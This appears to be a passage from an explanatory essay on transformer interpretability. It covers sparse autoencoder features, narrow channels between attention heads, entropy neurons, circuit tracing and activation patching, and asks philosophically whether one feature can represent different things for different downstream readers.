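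*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calculates such a number for each pair of features. In one example text, one pair interacted much more strongly than any other active pair. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead works from the weights, splitting the query and key matrices into simpler components and describing a head's attention scores as interactions between pairs of them.

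Features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the stream as a sum of a few active features chosen from thousands. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the stream. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) took the decoder directions of features in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B and calculated the queries and keys they would produce in the next layer. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention went to ten features. They called a feature a key hub if the ten features that attended to it most gave it, on average, more than 25% of their attention.

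Both kinds existed at every depth, but a typical feature had such a role in only a few heads. When Liu and Deng removed specialists on texts that strongly activated them, attention in the relevant head changed by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as when they removed a comparison feature active at the same position. For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37. The heads of one layer can therefore respond very differently to the same direction, although these ratios come from features chosen for being extreme.

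### When features overlap

The residual stream in GPT-2 small has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, and models seem to use many more features than they have dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and attention heads and layers can pick up features they don't use.

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and carries the features f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A reader with weights (1, 0) points along f₁ but also picks up 0.6 of f₂, so it receives 1.6 when both features are active with a strength of 1. A reader with weights (0.8, −0.6) picks up 0.8 of f₁ and none of f₂, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. So the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction in which the model writes it, which is one reason to keep a feature's encoder and decoder directions separate.

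Avoiding interference increases noise. To recover f₁ at full strength, the second reader has to scale its weights up to (1, −0.75). If the noise in the two dimensions is equal and independent, the noise in the reader's total is then 1.25 times as large as in either dimension. Adding a third feature, f₃ = (0, 1), would make interference unavoidable when reading f₁, because in two dimensions any weights that cancel both f₂ and f₃ also cancel f₁.

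Interference does less harm if the features are rarely active together. A neuron can also use a threshold to filter out weak interference. With weights of (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.7, it responds to f₁ at a strength of 1 but not to f₂ at the same strength, which gives only 0.6. At a strength of 2, however, f₂ gives 1.2, which exceeds the threshold.

### Narrow channels between heads

Researchers first showed in a small, well-studied circuit that particular heads communicate through very few dimensions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested the model GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Ann and Bob had lunch. Ann passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Bob". A "mover" head copies a name from earlier in the prompt. Four "inhibition" heads in earlier layers reduce its attention to the repeated name, "Ann", by writing a signal that the mover head's query reads.

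Merullo and colleagues took the matrix each inhibition head uses to write its output and split it into 64 components by singular value decomposition. Each component writes along a single direction. In one head, a single component matched the mover head's query weights far better than the others, scoring five standard deviations above the average. Removing the best-matching component from a single head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although for one of the four heads the removal had little effect.

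Merullo and colleagues also replaced an inhibition head's output with points along its one direction. Moving along this direction switched which name the mover head avoided, and the effect depended on whether a name came first or second, not on whose name it was. The inhibition heads received a signal about repeated words through a two-dimensional channel into their values. Merullo and colleagues found no comparably narrow channel in the case they tested for keys.

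They had to split the matrices because scores for whole heads were too noisy to pick out the pairs known to interact. Wang has since applied the whole-head score to every pair of heads in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and worked out what to expect by chance. If W is the matrix with which one part writes and R the matrix with which another reads, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

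where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a single writing direction and a single reading direction, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. With random orientations, C² averages 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

Between 70% and 89% of each model's head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, many of them below it. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs were above chance and 34% below for keys, compared with 25% above and 65% below for values. Heads therefore read some of what earlier heads write and avoid some of it, and the balance differs between keys and values. Wang's scores also identified the head that feeds the keys of the model's induction heads, which continue repeated text by copying whatever followed last time. This is compatible with the earlier failure to find a narrow channel for keys, since the signal may be spread over more dimensions.

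These scores measure which signals a reader's weights would let through, whether or not those signals occur in ordinary text. Wang therefore also tested the model's behaviour, using the weights to choose two directions and deleting them from the stream at every layer. In six models, this removed 82–96% of the benefit the model gets from seeing text repeated. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, compared with at most 0.2 for random directions, so much besides induction evidently depends on those two directions. An increase of 1.3 nats reduces the probability the model gives the correct next token to about a quarter of its former value, on a geometric average.

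### Writing where the output map barely reads

A part of the network can also affect the output through directions that the output map almost ignores. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found about a dozen such directions in GPT-2 small (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024). Some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely along them, with unusually large weights.

These neurons work through normalisation, which rescales the stream before the output map reads it. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and normalisation divides it by its length. The output map then multiplies the first two numbers by 10 to get the scores of tokens A and B, and does not use the third.

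| Stream | Length | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 88% |
| (3, 4, 12) | 13 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 68% |

The added 12 contributes nothing directly to either score, but it shrinks both. B still scores higher, but the model is less confident. This resembles the preparatory activity in monkeys that seems to set the gain of later eye movements.

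To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activity and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this while holding the normalisation scale at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six of the unusual neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. When text repeated itself, capping one of these neurons at its earlier average reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

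*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides a cleaner test by comparing GPT-2 Medium with a version that has no normalisation. Disabling three such neurons in the original lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalisation, disabling them changed neither entropy nor loss.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found autoencoder features in the same neglected directions, but only some of them had much effect on entropy. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that disabling entropy neurons often switched models between using information in the prompt and knowledge stored in their weights, and did so more often than disabling random sets of neurons. Entropy neurons may therefore affect more than confidence.

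### Following a feature through the network

Circuit tracing tries to map all the important influences between features on a given prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model had got right with less than 80% confidence.

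For any single prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values they had on that prompt, which makes the influence of one feature on another linear. The influence of a source feature s on a target t is then

A = a_s w_st

where a_s is the strength of the source and w_st adds up all the direct routes from what s writes to what t reads. In the simplest case, w_st is the dot product of the two directions. If f₂ from the earlier example has a strength of 2, a target that reads with weights (1, 0) gets 1.2 from it, while one that reads with (0.8, −0.6) gets nothing. The results form an attribution graph, which lists separately what each target receives from each source.

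In one example, the model had to complete an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" fed features that promote each word's first letter, which in turn fed features that promote "DAG". The word features also influenced the output directly. Pruning such a graph typically removes about 90% of its nodes and reduces the share of behaviour it explains by 20%. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model, the effects agreed with the graphs, with some exceptions.

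Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they show what a head copies but not why it attended where it did. The word "National" hardly appears in the acronym graph, perhaps because it acts mainly through attention. The graphs also hold the normalisation scale fixed, so they leave out the route by which entropy neurons work. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added to the graphs the feature interactions that produce attention patterns. An open software library, described in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), lets others build and test feature circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

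### What activates a feature and what it causes

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, but its effects depend on the heads and layers that read it and may not match the label. For example, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covered the inputs that activated it.

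Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared input-based labels, drawn from the texts that activate a feature, with output-based labels, drawn from the tokens that the output map scores highest for the feature's direction. A second language model read three sets of text, one generated while the feature was amplified and two generated for random features, and had to pick the set that matched the label. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, it succeeded 49.2% of the time with input-based labels and 56.5% with output-based ones, where chance is 33%. Input-based labels were better at predicting what activates a feature.

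Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two labels by hand for 100 features:

- In 41% of cases, the labels were similar.
- In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label.
- In another 23%, the labels covered different aspects that made sense together. One feature responded to competition in business and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".
- In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

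They considered only labels that had passed both tests, so poor labelling is unlikely to explain all the mismatches.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a sharper division between features that reflect the input and features that affect the output. They gave about 6,800 features in two Gemma-2 models an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the output map ranks highest for each feature. The input score is the share of the feature's activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes the listed tokens. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. A feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but amplifying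 it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared. Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an input score of 0 made the model write about hair.

The input score makes divergence look more common than it did in the comparison by hand. The hair feature's score of 0 means only that it didn't respond to the listed words for hair, and it may have responded to something else recognisable. Divergence still has practical consequences. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, amplifying the rest was two to three times as effective at steering the model towards a chosen topic.

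The two sides agree more often for features that respond to just one token. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the output map ranked the activating token first for 89% of these features. Agreement also depends on the model's design. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens at the start and to score them at the end, while Llama-3.1-8B uses separate ones. Liu and Deng found that features in Llama's early layers lined up with input tokens but almost never with coherent groups of output tokens, and that features in late layers did the opposite. In Gemma-2, both kinds of alignment were common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle.

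Newer methods for labelling features, such as *SAEExplainer* (2026), report both an input test and an output test. The two tests together can still miss a feature that mainly redirects attention. Liu and Deng found that the features that most strongly influenced attention in Gemma-2 tended to have no clear link to particular tokens.

### Changing one path at a time

Amplifying a feature changes what all its readers receive. In a path-specific intervention, the researcher gives one reader the edited residual stream and the others the original. For example, the researcher can recalculate a single head's query with the feature removed and leave its key, its value and the other heads alone. Stolfo and colleagues did something similar when they held the normalisation scale fixed.

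The effects along separate paths do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose an attention score is the product of a query strength and a key strength, both equal to 1, and an edit raises both to 2. The score rises from 1 to 4, a change of 3. Editing only the query or only the key adds 1. The remaining 1 appears only when both change, so it can't be attributed to either path alone.

Another common method, activation patching, copies part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes accordingly, researchers often conclude that the network uses the copied part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden neurons. In a version with simple numbers, an input of x gives the state (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron follows the input but has no effect on the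 output. The second can affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output rises from 1 to 3, as it would if the input were 3. This happens because the patch turns a difference in the first neuron, which later weights ignore, into activity in the second, which is normally silent. The result can look like evidence that the network stores x along this direction. Splitting the direction into the part that later weights read and the part they ignore exposes the error. The part they read is the second neuron alone, which is 0 in both runs, so patching that part does nothing.

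Whether this happens in real language models is in dispute. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that in 2024 Wu and colleagues rejected the dormant-pathway interpretation of one such case. Their own, more general account is that if one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-neuron network, patching the whole state raises the output by 2. The misleading direction contributes 2, the direction (1, −1, 0) contributes −2, and the third neuron contributes 2. A part can even have a larger effect than the whole if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. By their formula, patching the most effective single direction in this network would raise the output by about 4.2.

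Training can find such directions. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, learns which direction to patch and is often trained to change the output as much as possible. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it on the difference between positive and negative film reviews. Patching the learned direction just before the output map had three times the effect of patching the whole state there. When they instead trained the method to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared. The same held across fourteen models. Directions learned with the usual objective also had effects, mostly by altering attention, at places in the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect. A strong effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the network's own readers use it.

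## Do features in transformers represent different things for different readers?

Several heads and layers can respond to the same feature without it representing something different for each of them. On a consumer-based theory, the feature would have different contents for different readers only if some process gave those readers functions, as evolution and learning do in animals. Each reader would also have to be a consumer of the feature, and the readers' responses would have to succeed under different conditions.

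### Does training supply functions?

A transformer's weights start random. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as the counterpart of natural selection, so that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss. The match is imperfect because gradient descent adjusts one set of weights rather than selecting among rivals, and nothing reproduces during training. The lack of reproduction matters on Millikan's account. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that, for Millikan, a linguistic device gets its function from its history of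 reproduction, whatever it does on a particular occasion. Garson's proposal is easier to satisfy because it requires no copying, and gradient descent strengthens connections that lower the loss and weakens those that raise it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also concludes that the functions relevant to representation can come from processes other than biological evolution.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a difficulty about how such functions begin. Teleosemantics explains content in systems where later parts already use signals in an organised way, but a randomly initialised network has no such organisation. A defender can answer that the first training updates need only the slight influence each random reader already has, and that functions emerge once this influence explains why the weights ended up as they did.

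If the loss defines success, the readers' success seems to depend on text and not on the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a state can represent something in the world if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so. In a later blog post, they say the most straightforward case is fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful or accurate, because accuracy depends on how the world is. They are more tentative about training on prediction alone, though they think it may be enough in narrow domains such as board games. The question about readers doesn't depend on this, since two readers could also need different facts about a text.

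### One loss and many readers

A head never gets a score of its own, so it may seem to have only a share in the model's single task. The calculation behind gradient descent is more specific than that. Suppose reader k receives y_k = w_k·x from the stream x, and a feature adds a·d to the stream. If δ_k is the change in the loss per unit of y_k, then, leaving out normalisation,

∂L/∂a = δ₁(w₁·d) + δ₂(w₂·d) + …

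∂L/∂w_k = δ_k x

Training updates whatever produces the feature using the first line, which adds up the effects of all the readers. It updates reader k using the second line, which contains only the effect of that reader's own input. In the game with hawks and clouds, giving every player the total payoff meant crediting freezing with a benefit that came from the pupils. Gradient descent avoids this mistake, so readers can have separate functions even though they share one loss.

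Such a function may not match any task a person would name. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, applies the disjunction problem to interpretability. Its example is a "horse" vector that also responds to a cow at night. One of the two speakers suggests looking at what training optimised the vector to do, as well as what it correlates with.

In the comments below the dialogue, one commenter objects that selection acts on the whole network and not necessarily on its components. Another asks whether any single component is under pressure, since a network could recognise objects well with detectors for odd mixtures of things. Single components are under pressure, because in the equations every weight that affects the loss has its own derivative. But this pressure need not produce a neuron that fires only for horses. Suppose one neuron fires for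 horses and submarines, another fires for horses and tarantulas, and a downstream reader responds only when both fire. The reader picks out horses, and the first neuron makes no mistake when it fires for a submarine. As with mixed-selective neurons, the vehicle that represents horses is the combination of neurons.

A third commenter points out that if cows at night never appeared in the past, nothing selected against responding to them. On Millikan's theory, the response can still be an error, because cows at night contributed nothing to the successes that preserved it.

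Whether an attention head counts as a consumer depends on how strictly a theory defines "consumer". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) define a representation's user as whatever the representation feeds into that performs the task in question. The user can be the whole system, one of its parts or an outsider such as a researcher. By this standard, both a head and the whole model qualify. Baker and colleagues add that the choice of user depends on the task we want to explain. On Cao's stricter view, at most the whole model would qualify.

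### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns philosophers' requirements for representation into tests. She divides a model at some layer into an earlier part, which produces a list of activations, and a later part, which turns them into an output. Relative to a task, the activations represent a property Z of the input if they meet three criteria:

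- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, be wrong about Z.

Researchers test whether the activations h contain information about Z by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict Z from h and checking it on new inputs. The mutual information I(Z;h) is at least H(Z), the uncertainty about Z before seeing h, minus the probe's average loss. For example, if singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number.

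Use is harder to test, because the weights of the later layers alone don't show how those layers decode a property like number. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers, favouring simple ones, such as linear probes. Her "ablate" intervention changes the activations so that every plausible, successful probe for the property becomes less certain, while the outputs of probes for other properties barely change. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information.

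For instance, a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Removing the information about grammatical number should bring both close to 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, its output might be worse, but this would suggest the intervention had disturbed something other than number.

Harding defines misrepresentation using a "correct" intervention, which moves the probes' answers towards the true value of Z and again leaves other properties alone. If this improves the output in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented Z. In her hypothetical example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the encoded part of speech to "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

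No experiment can check every probe or control for every other property, so Harding treats the definitions as ideals that experiments approximate. She says that one vehicle can have several contents, such as the number of a noun and the structure of its sentence. But her vehicle is the whole pattern of activations, which can carry these contents along different directions, as the prefrontal population does with motion and colour. She also treats everything after the chosen layer as a single downstream system, whereas testing for readout-relative content requires separating that system into readers.

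### A test with two readers

Suppose a feature Q activates at a double quotation mark that follows a space or a number. In 60% of cases the mark opens a quoted sentence, which begins with a capital letter. In 35% it opens a quoted phrase in lower case (he called it "progress"). In the other 5% it stands for inches (a 12" pipe).

Reader A, a feed-forward neuron, responds to Q by raising the probability of a capital letter from 10% to 60%. Reader B, an attention head, responds by raising the probability of a closing quotation mark at the next pause from 5% to 95%. For simplicity, suppose every quotation ends at the next pause and each reader responds to Q alone. Both probabilities are then right on average.

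An experimenter now removes Q from one reader's input at a time, as in the path-specific interventions described earlier. The table gives the resulting change in loss, in nats. A positive number means the reader's response to Q was lowering the loss.

| What the mark does | Q removed for A only | Q removed for B only |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a quoted sentence | +1.79 | +2.94 |
| Opens a quoted phrase | −0.81 | +2.94 |
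| Stands for inches | −0.81 | −2.94 |

For the quoted phrase, removing Q improves A's prediction and worsens B's. If we apply Harding's third criterion to each reader separately, Q therefore misrepresents the text for A but not for B. This is the result that would support assigning Q two contents, "a quoted sentence is starting" for A and "a quotation is open" for B. The experimenter would also have to show that both readers respond to the same direction and that neither uses information from the rest of the stream. Otherwise the readers might be using different vehicles.

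Harding's criterion of use doesn't extend easily to this case. Q is either on or off, so any change that lowers the probability a probe of Q assigns to a sentence starting also affects a probe for whether a quotation is open. The experimenter can't ablate one property while controlling for the other, and has to rely on inputs that have one property without the other, such as quoted phrases.

Even if the result were clear, someone could still reply that Q represents an open quotation for both readers, and that A merely predicts a capital letter. This reply is stronger here than in the case of the freezing animal, because the loss favors predictions that do well on average. A's response lowers the loss by 0.75 nats on average, and no other fixed response to Q would do better. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain hasn't necessarily made a mistake if the day stays dry. The opposite signs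 in the table show that the two readers' responses help under different conditions, but A's response may be the right one to an open quotation even when a phrase follows.

### Rival answers about the feature

Assigning a feature a separate content for each reader explains A's failure and B's success on the quoted phrase. It also fits the equations, in which each reader is trained on its own effect. Liu and Deng found that a typical feature had a specialised role in only a few heads, which eases the worry that every head and neuron would add another content. The reply about betting is a greater problem for this view, because it describes the same results with only one content.

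Another answer is that Q's total contribution to the loss fixes a single content. This extends the idea in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* from weights to features. It also matches training, because how the network learns to produce Q depends on the sum of Q's effects on the loss through all readers. The table's columns add up to a drop in loss of about 4.7 nats for a sentence and 2.1 for a phrase, and a rise of about 3.8 for an inch mark. These totals favour "a quotation is open". But the total for phrases hides A's failure on them, because B's gain is larger. This answer also risks giving all features the same function, lowering the loss. In the forum dialogue, one speaker remarks that a model that writes something false about the world may still be predicting text well, and so may not be wrong by its own standard.

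Researchers who label features from the texts that activate them in effect give a third answer, that the input determines the content. The label then stays the same however many readers a feature has. If A responds badly to a quoted phrase, Q is still correct and A has misused it. Baker and colleagues describe this kind of misuse in people wearing prism glasses, who at first reach to one side of an object even though their visual systems preserve the information about where it is. This answer faces the disjunction problem again, because inputs alone would make Q represent "a quotation or an inch mark". Neander's theory avoids this if training favoured Q for responding to quotations and not to inch marks, but explaining why it did so requires appealing again to the readers' benefits.

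*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers a different basis for content, a match between relations among a model's internal states and relations in the world. For example, when researchers gave GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical codes, it could produce suitable codes for other colours. Content of this kind would belong to a system of features and would not have to vary by reader. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such correspondences can contribute to content but deny that they are enough, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between two sets. If the relevant correspondences are the ones the model uses, content again depends partly on readers.

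The last answer is that Q has no determinate content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give this some support in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, though they do not draw this conclusion. They point out that sparse autoencoders with different settings split the same network into coarser or finer features, and they doubt that any one division is the true one. If Q is one feature in one autoencoder and three in another, it is hard to see what its single content could be. A comment on the forum dialogue makes the related point that interpretability tools need to account for the model's behaviour, not find a single right meaning.

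However, the results in the table wouldn't depend on which autoencoder first suggested Q. Once the experimenter has chosen a direction, the weights determine what each reader receives from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that models may have contents that don't match human concepts. Researchers who can't find a satisfactory label may therefore have found a content that has no English name.

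### Differences from brains

Writers and readers in a transformer train together on one loss. *Self-Organizing Language* (2025) argues that this kind of global coordination is incompatible with how neurons behave at the microscopic level. If the targets of a shared signal in a brain learn partly from their own local successes, they can favor different changes to that signal, and separate contents are easiest to defend in that situation. In a transformer, the feature and both readers are trained to reduce the same loss, which weakens the case that the feature represents something different for each reader. The separate derivatives for each reader strengthen the case somewhat, since they assign credit more precisely than a reward shared by a whole animal.

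Training in stages partly makes conflict possible again. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that functions can change, as when a wallpaper cleaner became the toy Play-Doh after its makers began to sell and redesign it for children. Suppose fine-tuning for accuracy produces a reader that uses Q to avoid presenting a quoted claim as fact. That reader and reader A would use Q because of different training objectives. But fine-tuning can also change A, so the older function may not survive unchanged.

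Several readers in a transformer often use the same feature, because every later layer can read every feature. All the heads in a layer receive the same full vector at each position, whereas two cells in a brain often receive different subsets of a population's signals. This makes shared features more likely in transformers, which favours the thesis.

But the same access gives each reader a way around the conflict. Suppose another feature, S, is active before half of the quoted sentences, perhaps because they follow "she said", and never before phrases or inch marks. Gradient descent changes A's weight on S in proportion to S's strength times A's error, which is the actual outcome (1 for a capital, 0 otherwise) minus the probability A gave to a capital. S is active in 30% of the cases, and A's error in those is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the average push is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 upwards. A will therefore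 learn to read S as well as Q. A's vehicle is then a combination of Q and S, while B's is still Q alone, so each vehicle can have one content. The conflict over Q lasts only where the stream contains no usable sign of which case is which, or where the network lacks the capacity to use one. On balance, universal access probably weakens the thesis.

Attention heads also weaken the case that one feature represents different things for different readers, because they are bilinear readers, whose attention scores depend on the query and key together. A head that reads feature Q as a key may use it in one text and not in another, depending on the query, so the head responds to the pair of positions. Two heads that combine Q with different queries therefore use different vehicles, as do two brain areas that combine one neuron with different partners.

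Researchers can inspect all of a transformer's weights, which makes the thesis easier to test but no more likely to be true. They can calculate whether two readers use the same direction, which they can seldom do in a brain. But on a historical theory, the finished weights don't settle what a feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that Shea accepts that Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person that lacks the original's history, would at first have no settled representational content. The same would hold for a network whose weights matched a trained model's by chance. To establish what Q is for, researchers would need to know how training shaped its readers, for example by studying copies of the model saved during training.
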